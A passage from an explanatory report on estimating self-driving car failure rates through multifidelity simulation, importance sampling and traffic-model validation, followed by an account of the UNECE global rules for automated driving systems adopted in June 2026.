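*Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods* (2026) describes multifidelity importance sampling, in which a tester uses a fast simulator only to choose where to sample and a detailed one to determine whether a run has failed. If the fast simulator's errors lead the tester to sample in the wrong places, the tester needs more runs, but the weights remain correct unless the fast simulator leaves out a whole region of failures.

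*Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* uses a correction instead:

true rate = rate in the cheap model + average of (detailed result − cheap result)

Suppose a fast simulator shows failures in 2 per cent of a million runs. The tester repeats 2,000 of those runs in a detailed simulator, and 30 fail only in the detailed simulator while ten fail only in the fast one. The correction is (30 − 10)/2,000, or 1 per cent, so the estimated failure rate is 3 per cent, with a standard error of 0.32 percentage points. Using only the 2,000 detailed runs would give a standard error of 0.38 points, so the million fast runs improve the precision only slightly. If the counts were three and one instead of 30 and ten, the standard error would fall to 0.1 points. The method is therefore useful when the simulators rarely disagree about failures, but those that Sorokin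 and colleagues tested disagreed often.

### Errors in the traffic model

All these estimates depend on f, the assumed probabilities in service, and small errors in f matter most at the extremes. In the normal example, if the real standard deviation is 1.05 instead of 1, the failure rate is 3.0 in a million instead of 1.02. A 5 per cent error in the standard deviation therefore makes the estimate about a third of the true rate, while the error bar from importance sampling remains at 10 per cent.

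Liu and colleagues checked their traffic model by comparing crashes among its simulated human drivers with real crash data. To simulate carelessness, the model gives each driver a small chance of temporarily overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles. The simulated crash rate was 2.93 per million miles, against 3.00 in the Michigan data, and the mix of crash types was close to that in Ann Arbor.

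This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers repeatedly adjusted the chances of different human errors until the simulated crashes matched recorded ones. A stronger test would be to fit the model to data from some years or cities and check its predictions against crashes in others. The researchers also had no road data to compare with the simulated traffic density, speeds and waiting times. Because Mcity is a closed track, the crash records come from other roads.

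Even a perfect match with old crash records would cover only how human drivers behave around each other. People may behave differently around an automated car, for instance by cutting in front of it because they expect it to brake, and the old records contain no such behaviour. The most direct check is to compare the predicted crash rate with the actual rate after release. A fleet with a predicted rate of 3 crashes per million miles should have about 30 in its first 10 million miles, give or take 5 or 6. If it had 50, the prediction was almost certainly too low.

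### The UN regulation

Regulators now require evidence of this kind. On 24 June 2026, a vehicle standards forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. UNECE's *ADS* (2026) summarises what manufacturers must do:

- run a system for managing safety
- test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads
- present a documented safety case that the system can handle the entire driving task
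- monitor the vehicles after release and report the results

According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), an automated driving system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver, and virtual test tools must meet strict credibility criteria. Under a UNECE proposal from June 2026, manufacturers must also document what each set of simulation tools covers and their limits. For the tests described above, that would mean stating that the simulator bypassed the sensors or that the traffic model had been fitted to one state's crashes.

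UNECE's summary sets no numerical limit on the failure rate. Its standards are "no unreasonable risk" and "a competent human driver", so the manufacturer and the authority can agree on a number or do without one. A manufacturer could therefore submit a long list of passed scenarios without estimating how often the system fails. The required monitoring of vehicles on the road partly makes up for this, because the data can show that an estimate is wrong.

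The forum adopted the same requirements under two treaties. Under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition of approvals, as The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains. China is drafting mandatory national standards with more detailed requirements, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

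As of October 2026, the rules had been adopted but were probably not yet in force. The secretary of the responsible working party expected them to take effect in January 2027, whereas WAM reported in June that they would take effect in about a month. Details of how authorities should judge the evidence were also unsettled. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) was a spring draft that the working party expected to restructure and refine for its mid-September meeting.
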